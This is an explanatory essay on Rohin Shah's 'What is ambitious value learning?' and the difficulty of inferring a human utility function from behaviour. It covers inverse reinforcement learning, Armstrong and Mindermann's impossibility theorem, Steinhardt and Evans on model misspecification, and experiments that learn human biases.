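# Rohin Shah's "What is ambitious value learning?" and the problem of learning a full human utility function

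## What did Shah mean by ambitious value learning?

Ambitious value learning is a proposed way of making advanced AI systems safe. The system would infer from human behaviour an explicit mathematical statement of what people care about, then act to bring about as much of that as it could. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student in AI at the University of California, Berkeley, described the idea in a short post, *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018). It was published on 1 November 2018 (GreaterWrong, 2018) on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on getting AI systems to do what people want.

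The post opens a three-part sequence called *Value Learning*. The first part covers ambitious value learning, the second revisits the arguments for giving an AI a utility function at all, and the third covers narrow value learning, a more modest aim confined to limited domains. Shah told a commenter that he would argue that ambitious value learning was difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for, mostly by collecting posts that other people had written. This was worth arguing because many people took something like ambitious value learning for granted. Garriga Alonso (2019), announcing a Cambridge reading group on these posts in *Ambitious Value Learning*, called it the "traditional" research agenda of AI safety, and almost the only option for anyone who pictures AI as pursuing long-term goals.

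### Utility functions, policies and inverse reinforcement learning

A utility function gives each possible history of the world a number, with higher numbers for better histories. For a commuter who either cycles to work or catches the bus, a history could be one way the week might go. The function might then add 10 points for each dry bike ride, 6 for each bus trip and 1 for each bike ride that leaves the commuter soaked.

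A policy describes what someone would do in every situation. The commuter's policy might include cycling under a clear sky and taking the bus in the rain, and it would also cover flu, strikes, punctures and circumstances that will never come up.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, a standard method of training AI systems, takes a reward function, which scores single states or actions, and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards from behaviour to the rewards. A program that watched the commuter for a month and saw them leave the bicycle at home on every wet morning would infer, without asking, that they consider a soaking worse than a bus ride.

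### The definition

Shah offers ambitious value learning as a solution to the specification problem, the problem of *defining* the behaviour we want from an AI system. He stresses defining because computing that behaviour is, in his account, the whole of AI safety. The definition can be hopelessly impractical, as long as it would determine in principle what the AI should do, perhaps given infinite computing power or endless questions to a human. He borrows a distinction from the AI company DeepMind between the ideal specification, what the designers wish for, and the design specification, the objective they build in. Ambitious value learning aims to make the two match exactly.

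Shah mentions two earlier attempts by others to reach the same target. Indirect normativity defines the goal through an idealised process, such as asking what people would conclude after long reflection. HCH is an imagined arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult copies of their own.

He then limits the discussion to an AI that has an explicit utility function and maximises the expected value of that function. If *u*(*h*) is the utility of a history *h*, and *P*(*h* | π) is the probability of that history when the AI follows policy π, then the AI picks the policy with the largest sum of *P*(*h* | π) × *u*(*h*) over all histories. Engineers may write *u* by hand or have the system learn it, but it must be an identifiable part of the AI.

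Shah assumes this model "by fiat" in the post, noting only that people often justify it by citing von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about rational preferences or AIXI (a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power), or by calling it the natural idealisation of reinforcement learning. He returns to the model in the second part of the sequence.

The function may depend on the whole history, whereas rewards in reinforcement learning typically depend only on the current state. Our commuter may not mind the bus but hate taking it three days running, and a description of Wednesday morning alone doesn't include the previous two rides. A function of the history can be converted into a function of the state by treating everything that has happened so far as part of the state. Shah accepted this when a commenter raised it, though he found it unnatural. It also causes a technical problem, because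 proofs that learning algorithms work well rely on ergodicity, roughly the assumption that a system keeps returning to the same states. That assumption fails when each state includes the complete history, since a complete history never repeats.

Ambitious value learning means learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for the AI to maximise. Writing the function by hand tends to fail, and Shah cites both conceptual arguments and experience with specification gaming, in which AI systems score highly on the stated objective in ways the designers never intended. Small errors in the function are enough to cause this. If an assistant is told to minimise the commuter's minutes in the rain, the best plan is for the commuter never to leave the house. If the designers add a rule that the commuter must reach the office, the best plan may be a taxi every day at ruinous cost. Machine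 learning is good at using data to find the right hypothesis in an enormous space of candidates, so perhaps the designers could supply data about human behaviour and let the system find the function.

One commenter doubted that learning from data changes much, because somebody still has to specify what counts as a human, what to do when a human is inconsistent, and how to infer goals from actions when many goals fit the same actions. An error in any of these could do the same damage as an error in a hand-written function. Shah answered that the next four posts made almost exactly these points. The commenter seems right that some part must still be written by hand. But that part might be much smaller and easier to get right than a full list of human values, in which case the proposal would still be progress.

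### Why copying people is not enough

Much work on IRL aims only to imitate people, which can at best match human performance. Suppose the commuter decides whether to cycle by looking out of the window at eight, and gets soaked whenever the rain starts at half past. A system that copies the commuter perfectly will also choose the bicycle on those mornings.

Shah calls his version ambitious because it aims to go beyond that point. A system that had learned the commuter's numbers could check the rain radar and recommend the bus. More generally, an AI that had learned what humans care about and was better than them at pursuing it could make the world better for them than they could themselves.

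The gain comes entirely from separating what the commuter wants from how well the commuter pursues it. A program that took every soaking as a deliberate choice would conclude that the commuter likes rain. Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2020), later suggested to Shah that finding out what people are trying to do requires finding out how they are trying to do it, and Shah agreed. The impossibility result in the sequence addresses whether behaviour can ever reveal both.

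### What Shah grants the proposal

Because the target is only a definition, Shah lets the proposal have as much computing power and data as anyone could want. The AI's designers may put a person in an arbitrarily complicated simulated environment, with false memories of their life so far, and see what they do. Shah added a sentence to the post to make this clear after Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the forum, asked whether the data would come from questioning people and watching them in real situations or from placing them in arbitrary virtual worlds.

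Repeating this for every environment and every set of memories would give the person's complete policy. Shah (2018), summarising the first posts in *Alignment Newsletter #31*, describes this as knowing how a particular human responds to all possible inputs, including life experiences and memories. Nobody could or should run this experiment, but imagining it supports a logical argument: if even this much evidence does not determine a person's values, then no realistic record of their behaviour will.

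The assumption also lets Shah set aside some problems that would matter a great deal in practice:

- **Acting before the function has converged.** A system with little data has a poor estimate of the utility function, and it may choose actions on the strength of that estimate. With unlimited data it can wait.
- **Distributional shift.** A function that fits the situations in the data may go wrong in situations unlike them. If the data already cover every situation, nothing lies outside them.
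- **Local minima.** Training methods improve a solution by small steps and can get stuck at one that beats all its neighbours but falls well short of the best. This can spoil the learning of the function, and it can also spoil the later search for actions that score well on it. Unlimited computing power allows a search of everything.

Even with a good utility function, all three problems come back when someone builds a real system with finite data, and the definition alone does not solve them. A beginner can know the rules of chess, which completely define perfect play, and still lose. Shah made the point again in *What is narrow value learning?* (2019), where he noted, with some annoyance at his own terminology, that he had made ambitious value learning about the definition of optimal behaviour. Producing that behaviour would also require a method such as deep reinforcement learning.

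### Does a full human utility function exist?

All of this assumes that humans have a utility function to learn. Shah left that open in the newsletter, writing that our utility function is too complex to write down, "if it even exists".

Wei Dai objected in the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?* that the virtual worlds would change the person being observed. Someone with different life experiences becomes a different person with different values. A person with false memories of a childhood in a monastery would not act on the values of the person whose utility function the AI was supposed to learn, and observations from all those invented lives would not fit one consistent function. The unlimited data meant to remove distributional shift for the AI would therefore cause distributional shift in the human.

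Shah said that the sequence would not tackle this, but he sketched a possible workaround. The experiment would start from the person as they are now, with their real memories, and add false ones only from the present moment on. Everything up to today would then count as part of the person, and the experiment would test only where that person goes from here. But he conceded that if different experiences really do make a different person with different values, then "the whole framework of getting the true human utility function is doomed", and so is any other scheme in which an AI maximises expected utility.

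Starting from the present person deals with the problem that a different childhood might have given them different values, but it doesn't settle how their values will change in the future. Someone who hears a convincing moral argument this year may end up with different life goals than if they had heard a rival argument first, and Shah thought this broadly correct. Nobody in the thread had evidence either way, but another participant hoped that the order of arguments would rarely make something a person now considers very important seem worthless to them, so that their values would still end up clustered around what they care about today.

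Another suggestion was to learn in two stages. The AI would first learn how the person now wants their life to go, perhaps with safety, good company and time to think. It would then learn the full utility function only from lives of that kind, which narrows the range of futures in a way the person would endorse. Shah pointed out that this relies on people being right about how they want their lives to go. For instance, someone might ask for freedom from manipulation when they would do better to let the AI argue with them about their values.

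Shah's other answer starts from a ranking of actions instead of looking for a function inside anyone's head. He was replying to the common objection that humans have no true utility function because they contradict themselves. In theory, he said, one could rank all possible sequences of actions, take the best, and find a utility function for which that sequence is optimal. This function exists as long as an ordering over action sequences exists, an assumption he thought very reasonable.

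The construction works, but it takes "best" as given. A commenter complained that "best" was as obscure as "true", since people ranking action sequences would face hard judgement calls and would never be sure they had made them correctly. Shah agreed that he was speaking normatively and assuming that some best way of making those calls exists. This is awkward because the argument shows that a suitable function exists by starting from the best behaviour, which the function was supposed to define.

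The ordering is also open to doubt. Ruth Chang, a philosopher and Oxford's Professor of Jurisprudence, rejects the assumption that any value must be better than, worse than, or equal to any other. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the Oxford student newspaper, she accepts this "trichotomy" for lengths and weights but not for values, and adds a fourth relation, parity. The interview's example is a choice between becoming a commercial lawyer and a philosopher. Neither career is better and they are not equally good, yet the chooser can compare them and may have all the relevant information. Chang has also brought her work on value into the debate about AI. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a February 2025 talk in which she described two fundamental mistakes about human values in the design of AI.

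A utility function that gives each option a single number cannot represent parity. Suppose the legal career *L* and the philosophical career *P* are on a par, and let *L*+ be the legal career with a slightly higher salary. *L*+ is better than *L*, but a small raise is unlikely to settle the choice, so *L*+ is still on a par with *P*. If options on a par get the same number, then *u*(*L*) = *u*(*P*) = *u*(*L*+), but *u*(*L*+) has to be greater than *u*(*L*). If they get different numbers, the function ranks one career above the other, although neither is better. A defender of complete rankings can reply that one career *is* better and the chooser just cannot tell which. The salary test does not rule that out, since a person who was merely ignorant would hesitate in the same way.

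Even if Chang is right, Shah's construction still works in a weaker form, because it requires only a sequence of actions that no other sequence is better than, not a complete ranking. At least one such sequence exists if there are finitely many options and "better than" is never circular. The utility function assigns 1 to that sequence and 0 to every other. Parity means that there may be many such sequences, and that human values give no reason to pick one over another, so there would be no single true utility function. An AI could still follow any one of them without passing over a better sequence.

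Such a function is nearly useless as a guide, though, because it scores a trivial slip and a catastrophe alike at 0. A system that can make mistakes or has to act under uncertainty also needs sensible scores for second-best outcomes, and this function doesn't distinguish between them. Shah was fairly relaxed about falling short of the ideal, writing that it might mean ending up with something only very slightly suboptimal. That is plausible if the only difficulty is choosing between two excellent futures, but much less comforting if the AI has misread what people were trying to do in the first place.

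## Can a person's values be read off from behaviour alone?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already stated the simplest form of this worry, which he called the easy goal inference problem, in a post that Shah reprinted next in the sequence. Suppose we have unlimited computing power and a person's complete policy, as a table of what they would do after any series of observations. The task is to work out what the person wants, even roughly and in whatever notation we like. The problem is "easy" because it is ambitious value learning with all the data and computing power that Shah allows. Christiano thought it was still wide open, even for a person making simple decisions in a toy universe.

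An AI that simply followed this table would copy our commuter, including the mistakes that get the commuter soaked. In most of machine learning, making a model more accurate makes it better, but that can't help here because this model is already perfectly accurate.

To do better than the commuter, the AI has to identify which entries in the table are mistakes. This requires a mistake model, which is an assumption about how a person's behaviour departs from what would best serve their values. Christiano therefore called the mistake model "the main affair". A crude one is good enough for driving, where people act fairly sensibly, but he doubted it would be enough for designing a city or running a company.

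An AI can't learn a person's values and mistakes together from the same data without further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

### Every reward function fits every policy

They describe a person with a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The reward function scores each action in each state with a number between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes everything that affects how the person acts on what they want, including skill, forgetfulness, bias and false beliefs. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the person's policy π when *p*(*R*) = π.

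Each compatible pair is a possible explanation of the person's behaviour. All of them predict the same actions, so once we know the whole policy, no further observation can favour one pair over another.

**Theorem.** For every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π.

**Proof.** Let *p* be the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Then *p*(*R*) = π, whatever *R* is.

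Rejecting that planner because nobody is like it requires a belief about how people's actions relate to their wishes, and the table of actions doesn't contain that belief. Armstrong and Mindermann connect the result to David Hume's point that we can't derive how things ought to be from how they are without an assumption that links the two.

Researchers already knew of other ambiguities in IRL. One is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Others disappear if we can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. The ambiguity in the theorem remains however many environments we watch the person in, because it comes from not knowing how rational the person is.

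Economists who infer preferences from choices usually avoid the problem by assuming rationality. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this assumption as the shared starting point of their field and IRL, and note that several reward functions can still explain the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that any IRL algorithm needs a model of how behaviour relates to reward. We can learn something about the reward if we fix the planner, which is the model of how a person's reward leads to their behaviour, but we have to choose that planner ourselves.

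### Coffee in the morning, tea in the evening

Suppose our commuter's life has two states, morning and evening, and two actions, drinking coffee and drinking tea. They drink coffee in the morning and tea in the evening, and that is their whole policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann's three "degenerate" pairs all fit it:

- **An indifferent planner with zero reward.** The commuter wants nothing, and drinks coffee and then tea regardless.
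- **A greedy planner with a reward for whatever the commuter does.** The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function, *R*<sub>π</sub>, gives 1 to the action that π prescribes and 0 to the other.
- **An anti-greedy planner with the negative of that reward.** The commuter hates coffee in the morning and tea in the evening, and always picks the action with the lowest reward.

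Now let an AI take over the drinks and maximise each reward function.

| | Zero reward | *R*<sub>π</sub> | −*R*<sub>π</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee in the morning | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Tea in the morning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coffee in the evening | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tea in the evening | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| What the AI serves | Anything | Coffee, then tea | Tea, then coffee |

With zero reward, the AI has no reason to prefer one drink to another. With *R*<sub>π</sub>, it copies the commuter, including any mistakes. With −*R*<sub>π</sub>, which treats every choice the commuter makes as wrong, it does the opposite.

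A less silly explanation is that the commuter may enjoy coffee at both times, but in the evening takes whichever tin is at the front of the cupboard, which happens to be the tea. An AI that believed this would serve coffee twice a day. To test it, we could move the coffee to the front. If the commuter then switched to coffee, most of us would put the evening tea down to habit, but someone who enjoyed using the nearest tin would also switch.

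### How bad could a wrong guess be?

Regret measures how much value a policy loses, by a given reward function, compared with the best possible policy. Write *V*<sub>*R*</sub>(α) for the total reward that the AI's policy α can expect under *R*. Then Reg(α, *R*) is the highest value that any policy achieves under *R*, minus *V*<sub>*R*</sub>(α). Armstrong and Mindermann take over a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved for a similar problem. For every policy α,

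max<sub>*R*</sub> Reg(α, *R*) ≥ ½ max<sub>α′, *R*</sub> Reg(α′, *R*).

Whatever policy α the AI follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy. Let *R* be the reward function that allows the largest regret. The regret of α under *R* is the best achievable value minus *V*<sub>*R*</sub>(α), and its regret under −*R* is *V*<sub>*R*</sub>(α) minus the worst achievable value. These two regrets add up to the gap between the best and worst values, which is the largest possible regret, so at least one of them is half of that or more.

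For the two drinks, the best possible day scores 2 and the worst −2, so the largest possible regret is 4. An AI that always serves coffee and then tea would have a regret of 4 if the commuter disliked both choices. An AI that tosses a coin for each drink scores at worst 0 on average when the best possible score is 2, so its worst-case regret is 2. An AI that has learned nothing about the commuter's wishes cannot achieve a lower worst-case regret than this.

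This is a bound on the worst case, so it doesn't show that a large loss is likely. It allows even for a commuter who hates every drink they choose, because the AI can't rule out that commuter from behaviour alone.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Scientists constantly face rival theories that fit the same data, and they favour the simpler ones. Armstrong first set out the argument in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, where he writes that he had thought favouring simplicity might help here too. He had in mind Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

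Applying *p* to *R* produces π, so any compatible pair already encodes the policy and can't be much simpler than π itself. The degenerate pairs add only a line or two of code to π, such as "ignore the input and return π" or "score 1 if π would do this, otherwise 0", so they must be close to the simplest compatible pair.

Negation is also a problem. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that flips the sign of the reward and then does what *p* would do. If (*p*, *R*) fits the policy, so does (−*p*, −*R*), because the two minus signs cancel. The second pair is only two minus signs longer. Suppose our commuter wants to stay dry and is a bit careless about the forecast. The explanation that they want to get wet but plan, a bit carelessly, to stay dry is about as simple.

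Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the result still holds when simplicity depends on running time as well as length, although for the greedy pairs the planner must be able to read the reward function's code. Limiting only the reward's complexity would favour zero reward, and limiting only the planner's would favour the greedy planner. Requiring the two to be similarly complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but one could still explain behaviour in the mornings with the indifferent planner and behaviour in the evenings with the greedy one.

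The nearest equivalent in machine learning is regularisation, which penalises complicated models during training. In his introduction to Armstrong's post, Shah wrote that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly carry over, but he took it as a hint that regularisation would fail too.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

The theorem that every reward fits every policy holds without conditions, but the simplicity results depend on using a "reasonable" programming language. They need some such condition because one could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the true explanation and every other explanation takes a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann count a language as reasonable if building the degenerate pairs and flipping the signs adds at most a small constant *c* to the length of a program. This condition is mild, since ordinary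 languages can do these things in a few lines, but Armstrong and Mindermann leave how small *c* has to be to intuition.

They also conjecture that the sensible pair, which matches human judgements about what counts as a mistake, is more complex than the degenerate pairs. They give several reasons. Biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, across cultures and within them, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. Nobody has found a simple way to infer values from behaviour, despite thousands of years of trying.

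The conjecture requires the sensible pair to contain a lot of information beyond the shortest description of the policy. The intricacy of biases is weak evidence for this, because biases affect behaviour and so any description of the policy has to include them too. Disagreement about rationality is better evidence. If two cultures would explain the same behaviour differently, something besides the behaviour has to settle which explanation we mean. But the shortest program for a person's behaviour might generate that behaviour from their values and failings, in which case the sensible pair would be among the simplest.

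This would matter more than the phrase "close to the simplest" suggests. The standard way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's prior probability for each additional bit of length, so an explanation 20 bits shorter than another has a prior probability about a million times higher. If the conjecture is false, a preference for simplicity might well reject the indifferent and greedy planners. It would still be a poor way to choose between (*p*, *R*) and (−*p*, −*R*), because their lengths differ by only a few bits, and that difference could depend on quirks of the programming language. A system that chose the wrong pair would work against everything the person valued.

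### Ruling out the absurd answers

A commenter on Armstrong's post thought all this gave too much weight to explanations that common sense immediately rejects. The commenter had picked up a knife that morning and could have stabbed themselves, but made a sandwich instead. One observation like this seems enough to rule out any reward function on which they wanted to be stabbed, and probably also the one on which they didn't care.

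Armstrong agreed that it is easy to reject any particular reward function. But the space of reward functions is vast, and many of the wrong ones are simpler than the right one. He argued that ruling them out one constraint at a time would amount to writing the right one by hand. The commenter answered that the sandwich test rules out many reward functions at once, and that a modest number of such tests might leave mostly harmless ones, though neither of them could show how many tests would be enough.

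The sandwich test also rules out a wish to be stabbed only if we assume that the commenter was getting what they wanted. Everyone would accept that assumption, but we can't get it from the observation alone.

The commenter then proposed a scoring rule favouring pairs that predict behaviour, reward functions that give high scores to what people do, and simplicity in both parts. One problem, which the thread didn't raise, is that the reward function that gives the highest scores to what people do is *R*<sub>π</sub>, which leads back to copying. Only the preference for simple rewards works against this.

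Weaker assumptions can go wrong too, even the seemingly safe one that people pursue their values better than they would by acting at random. Another participant asked what would happen if human choices, through effects nobody yet understands, were making a dystopia more likely than random choices would. An AI that assumed people do better than random would conclude that they wanted the dystopia.

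### How people read one another

People judge each other's goals all the time, and they often agree. This ought to be impossible if behaviour fits every possible set of values.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so people must be adding something they did not get from observation. The two call these additions normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. For example, a shopper might pay more for chocolate because their social security number ends in 95. Their behaviour is consistent with enjoying prices close to their own number. Nobody believes this explanation, and we readily call the effect a bias, but that judgement relies on a normative assumption.

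In a later post, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong compares the habit of attributing preferences to people with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires because doing so helps us predict it. Armstrong thinks we attribute preferences for a different purpose, to find out what would satisfy the person.

People's success at understanding each other therefore does not contradict the theorem, but it is encouraging for value learning because it shows that workable assumptions exist and that ordinary people can hold them. It is less clear how widely these assumptions apply. One commenter thought that people understand each other mainly within groups of similar people, and would find most strangers puzzling. An AI that planned for everyone would have to apply the assumptions well outside such groups. Armstrong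 has since started a research programme to write the assumptions down, and he told the sandwich commenter that the work was proving long and complicated.

### Looking inside

A policy records only what someone does, so perhaps we should look at how they decide. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which this works. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. Only four tens can beat her. Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have judged from his manner that he holds the tens, and hope to flatter him by letting him win big. Both reward functions lead her to call, even though they are exact negatives of each other in this hand.

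If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Reading the code would tell us which version she is, which we could not learn from her call, provided that the variable named "chance of winning" really does represent her chance of winning. A brain's internal states have no such labels, and working out what they represent is a hard problem in itself. We could also watch Alice play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards, but interpreting that behaviour would again depend on normative assumptions.

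Sometimes even an agent's full code isn't enough to determine its values. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong imagines an agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. The switch could be coercive brain surgery, a release from tiresome social obligations, or a change in what the agent enjoys, and the code is the same in all three cases. Some commenters replied that such a simple device has no values to find, any more than a retractable pen does. That seems right about the device, but Armstrong answered that many human values, the ones people haven't examined much, also change under influences that may or may not be relevant to them.

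Researchers now face the same difficulties when they try to infer the goals of AI systems. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, consider a mouse heading for some cheese. It may want this piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and in a maze without cheese, a mouse that wants cheese looks the same as one that is wandering. Looking inside the mouse is also problematic, because different mechanisms can produce the same goal, and the mouse may be searching only for "something yellow". They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but classifiers given the raw weights did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, but the failure of one method on toy networks is weak evidence for such a general claim.

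Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, learned more by studying a language model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. They asked the model to find its way across a grid to a goal square, and trained a classifier to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid from that activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal were therefore probably mistakes about where things were, although the team could not establish that the map caused the moves.

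Value learning needs this kind of separation, but the team already knew the contents of the grids they trained the classifier on, and they knew the goal because they had put it in the prompt. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a theorem with a similar pattern. If we know an agent's goal, and the agent performs well across enough altered environments, we can infer from its choices how it thinks the world works. Levine adds that recovering both the goal and the beliefs from behaviour alone is impossible, even in principle, without further assumptions.

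## Can a model of human mistakes close the gap?

Since an AI can't separate values from mistakes by observing behaviour alone, its designers could write a model of human mistakes by hand. They could start with the biases psychologists know about and add more whenever the AI misread someone. Shah expected such a model to be incomplete and inaccurate, but still better than assuming people never make mistakes. Jacob Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, which Shah reprinted as the next post, explains why a slightly wrong model can do more damage than one might expect.

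### Good predictions from a wrong model

A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, matches the process that produced the data. Steinhardt illustrates this with a straight line fitted to part of a quadratic curve. Suppose the curve is *y* = *x*² and all the data lie between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1. The best-fitting line is *y* = *x* − 1/6, which is off by at most 1/6 in that range. At *x* = 10, the line gives about 9.8, but the true value is 100. Another million points between 0 and 1 would produce the same line. More data fixes overfitting, where a model fits noise in the data, but not misspecification.

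A commenter replied that a capable AI would notice the curve and stop using a line. That works for curves because anyone can compare the line with the points. Machine learning is good at predicting what it can observe, but the real utility function is hidden, so nobody can compare an inferred one with it.

In Steinhardt's other example, an economist infers how much shoppers value different drinks from what they buy. Shoppers prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data don't include the temperature. The model may then attribute the preference to something else that varies with temperature, or it may make the drinks' utilities more similar so that random noise can explain the variation. It can still predict sales well in similar conditions, but as Steinhardt points out, a variable labeled "utility" in the model isn't necessarily the shopper's utility.

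### Alice's deadline and the 99 boring days

Steinhardt wrote the following post with Owain Evans, who works on inferring preferences from behaviour. They imagine another Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. The work carries a penalty of 1, and finishing brings a reward *R*. Finishing earlier is very slightly better. A program has to infer *R* by watching her. Alice relaxes for eight days and does the work on the ninth.

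A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or never, because waiting gains them nothing. But people often put off things they care about. One explanation is hyperbolic discounting, which gives the present too much weight compared with the future. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow. For Alice, tomorrow's work may feel half as unpleasant as today's, while a day's delay hardly changes how she feels about a distant reward, so every morning until the last day it seems best to start tomorrow.

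Steinhardt and Evans compared two models of Alice. One assumes that she is rational apart from some random noise, as most IRL does. The other also allows for hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength. After six days, the first model gave a very high probability that *R* was below 1, meaning that Alice didn't care enough about the task to do the work. When she finished on the ninth day, its estimate of *R* returned to roughly its starting point. The model could fit eight days of waiting followed by work only by treating her choices as very noisy, and noisy choices are weak evidence of what someone wants. The second model never gave a high probability to her not caring enough.

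The second model did better because its designers had included the right bias. It could have misread Alice too if she had waited because she thought the paper would take an hour. Steinhardt and Evans give similar examples of missing knowledge. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a program that assumes they knew would infer that they wanted a walk. It would also infer that someone who keeps forgetting their password wants to reset it.

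They also imagine a person who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of their actions. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but small errors about how the work leads to the goal could bring it below 99%, and choosing the more accurate model would then mean choosing the wrong values.

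Finer details of behaviour might reveal a person's goals, since people study for an exam differently from how they read for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable but not certain, because a more realistic model doesn't always predict better. In language modelling, for example, simple models that treated text as a sequence of words predicted the next word better than models built on grammatical trees, although linguists thought the trees were closer to how language works. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the person's goals.

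The complete policy that Shah allows would help here, because it includes what the person would do if the exam were cancelled on day 50. Someone who loves boring work would presumably carry on. Alice's case is harder, because even her complete policy has to be interpreted using some model of how she makes decisions.

### Learning the mistakes from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn human biases instead of choosing them in advance. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A program that attributed this to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

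To get around the impossibility theorem, the team assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the program knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

They tested this on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids, each with rewards or penalties on seven squares. One simulated person planned optimally. The other five were a hyperbolic discounter who foresaw future temptations, another who did not, a short-sighted planner, one who was overconfident about where their moves would take them, and one who was underconfident. Each of the six also had a noisy version, making twelve in all.

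A neural network acted as the planner, turning a map and a reward function into a policy. In the method with known rewards, the team trained the network on 7,000 examples with the rewards supplied, then kept it fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained another 1,000. In the near-optimal method, they first trained the network to imitate optimal planning, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 examples of biased behaviour. They scored each method by planning optimally for the rewards it had inferred and measuring what fraction of the highest possible true reward the plan earned.

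| How the program modelled the person | Average of all twelve | Optimal person | Noisy optimal person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Assumed noisy but rational | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Learned, with some known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Learned, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Learned, without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Assumed optimal, exact planner instead of network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

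On average, learning the biases worked better than either fixed assumption. Without the near-optimal start, the inferred rewards were almost worthless, which is consistent with the impossibility theorem. Shah told Filan in 2020 that he had expected known rewards to help much more than they did.

The network was also a poor planner. For an optimal person, replacing it with an exact planning algorithm raised the score to 98.1%, and Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using a network was much larger than the gain from learning biases. This holds for the people without noise, for whom the exact planner scored between 87.5% and 98.9% even when they were biased. But the exact planner did terribly with some of the noisy people, and on average it scored well below both learning methods.

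No real people took part, and the tasks were simple. Shah told Filan that a program mostly had to find the best square. The program also knew how the simulated world worked. The biases affected only planning, but Filan pointed out that many human biases are false beliefs about the world. The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks is also strong, since the same person may be careful with money but bad at meeting deadlines. By the time of the interview, Shah was "not at all convinced" that the paper would matter for aligning advanced AI.

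### Which errors are harmless?

Every model of human decisions will be wrong somewhere, so it would help to know which errors matter. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked whether, given unlimited data and a particular error in the model, the learned reward function is guaranteed to have the same best policies as the true one. They also asked whether it is guaranteed to meet the stricter standard of ranking all policies in the same order.

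If a model assumes perfectly optimal behaviour and is wrong in any way, the reward function learned with it is not guaranteed to have the right best policies or to rank all policies correctly. Boltzmann rationality, the usual model of noisy choice, tolerates more error. It makes the probability of an action *a* proportional to exp(β*Q*(*a*)), where *Q*(*a*) is the total future reward the person can expect after taking it, and β measures how reliably they choose better actions. The learned reward function will have the right best policies as long as the real person has some chance of taking every action and takes the best ones most often. It will rank all policies correctly only if the model is right apart from the value of β.

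For example, suppose our commuter takes the best option on nine mornings out of ten and otherwise picks one of the others at random. A Boltzmann-rational commuter would instead pick terrible options less often than slightly bad ones. The program would still learn which option is best, but it would wrongly infer that the others are equally bad. The guarantee also doesn't cover someone who usually gets a particular decision wrong, as Alice does on each of the first eight days.

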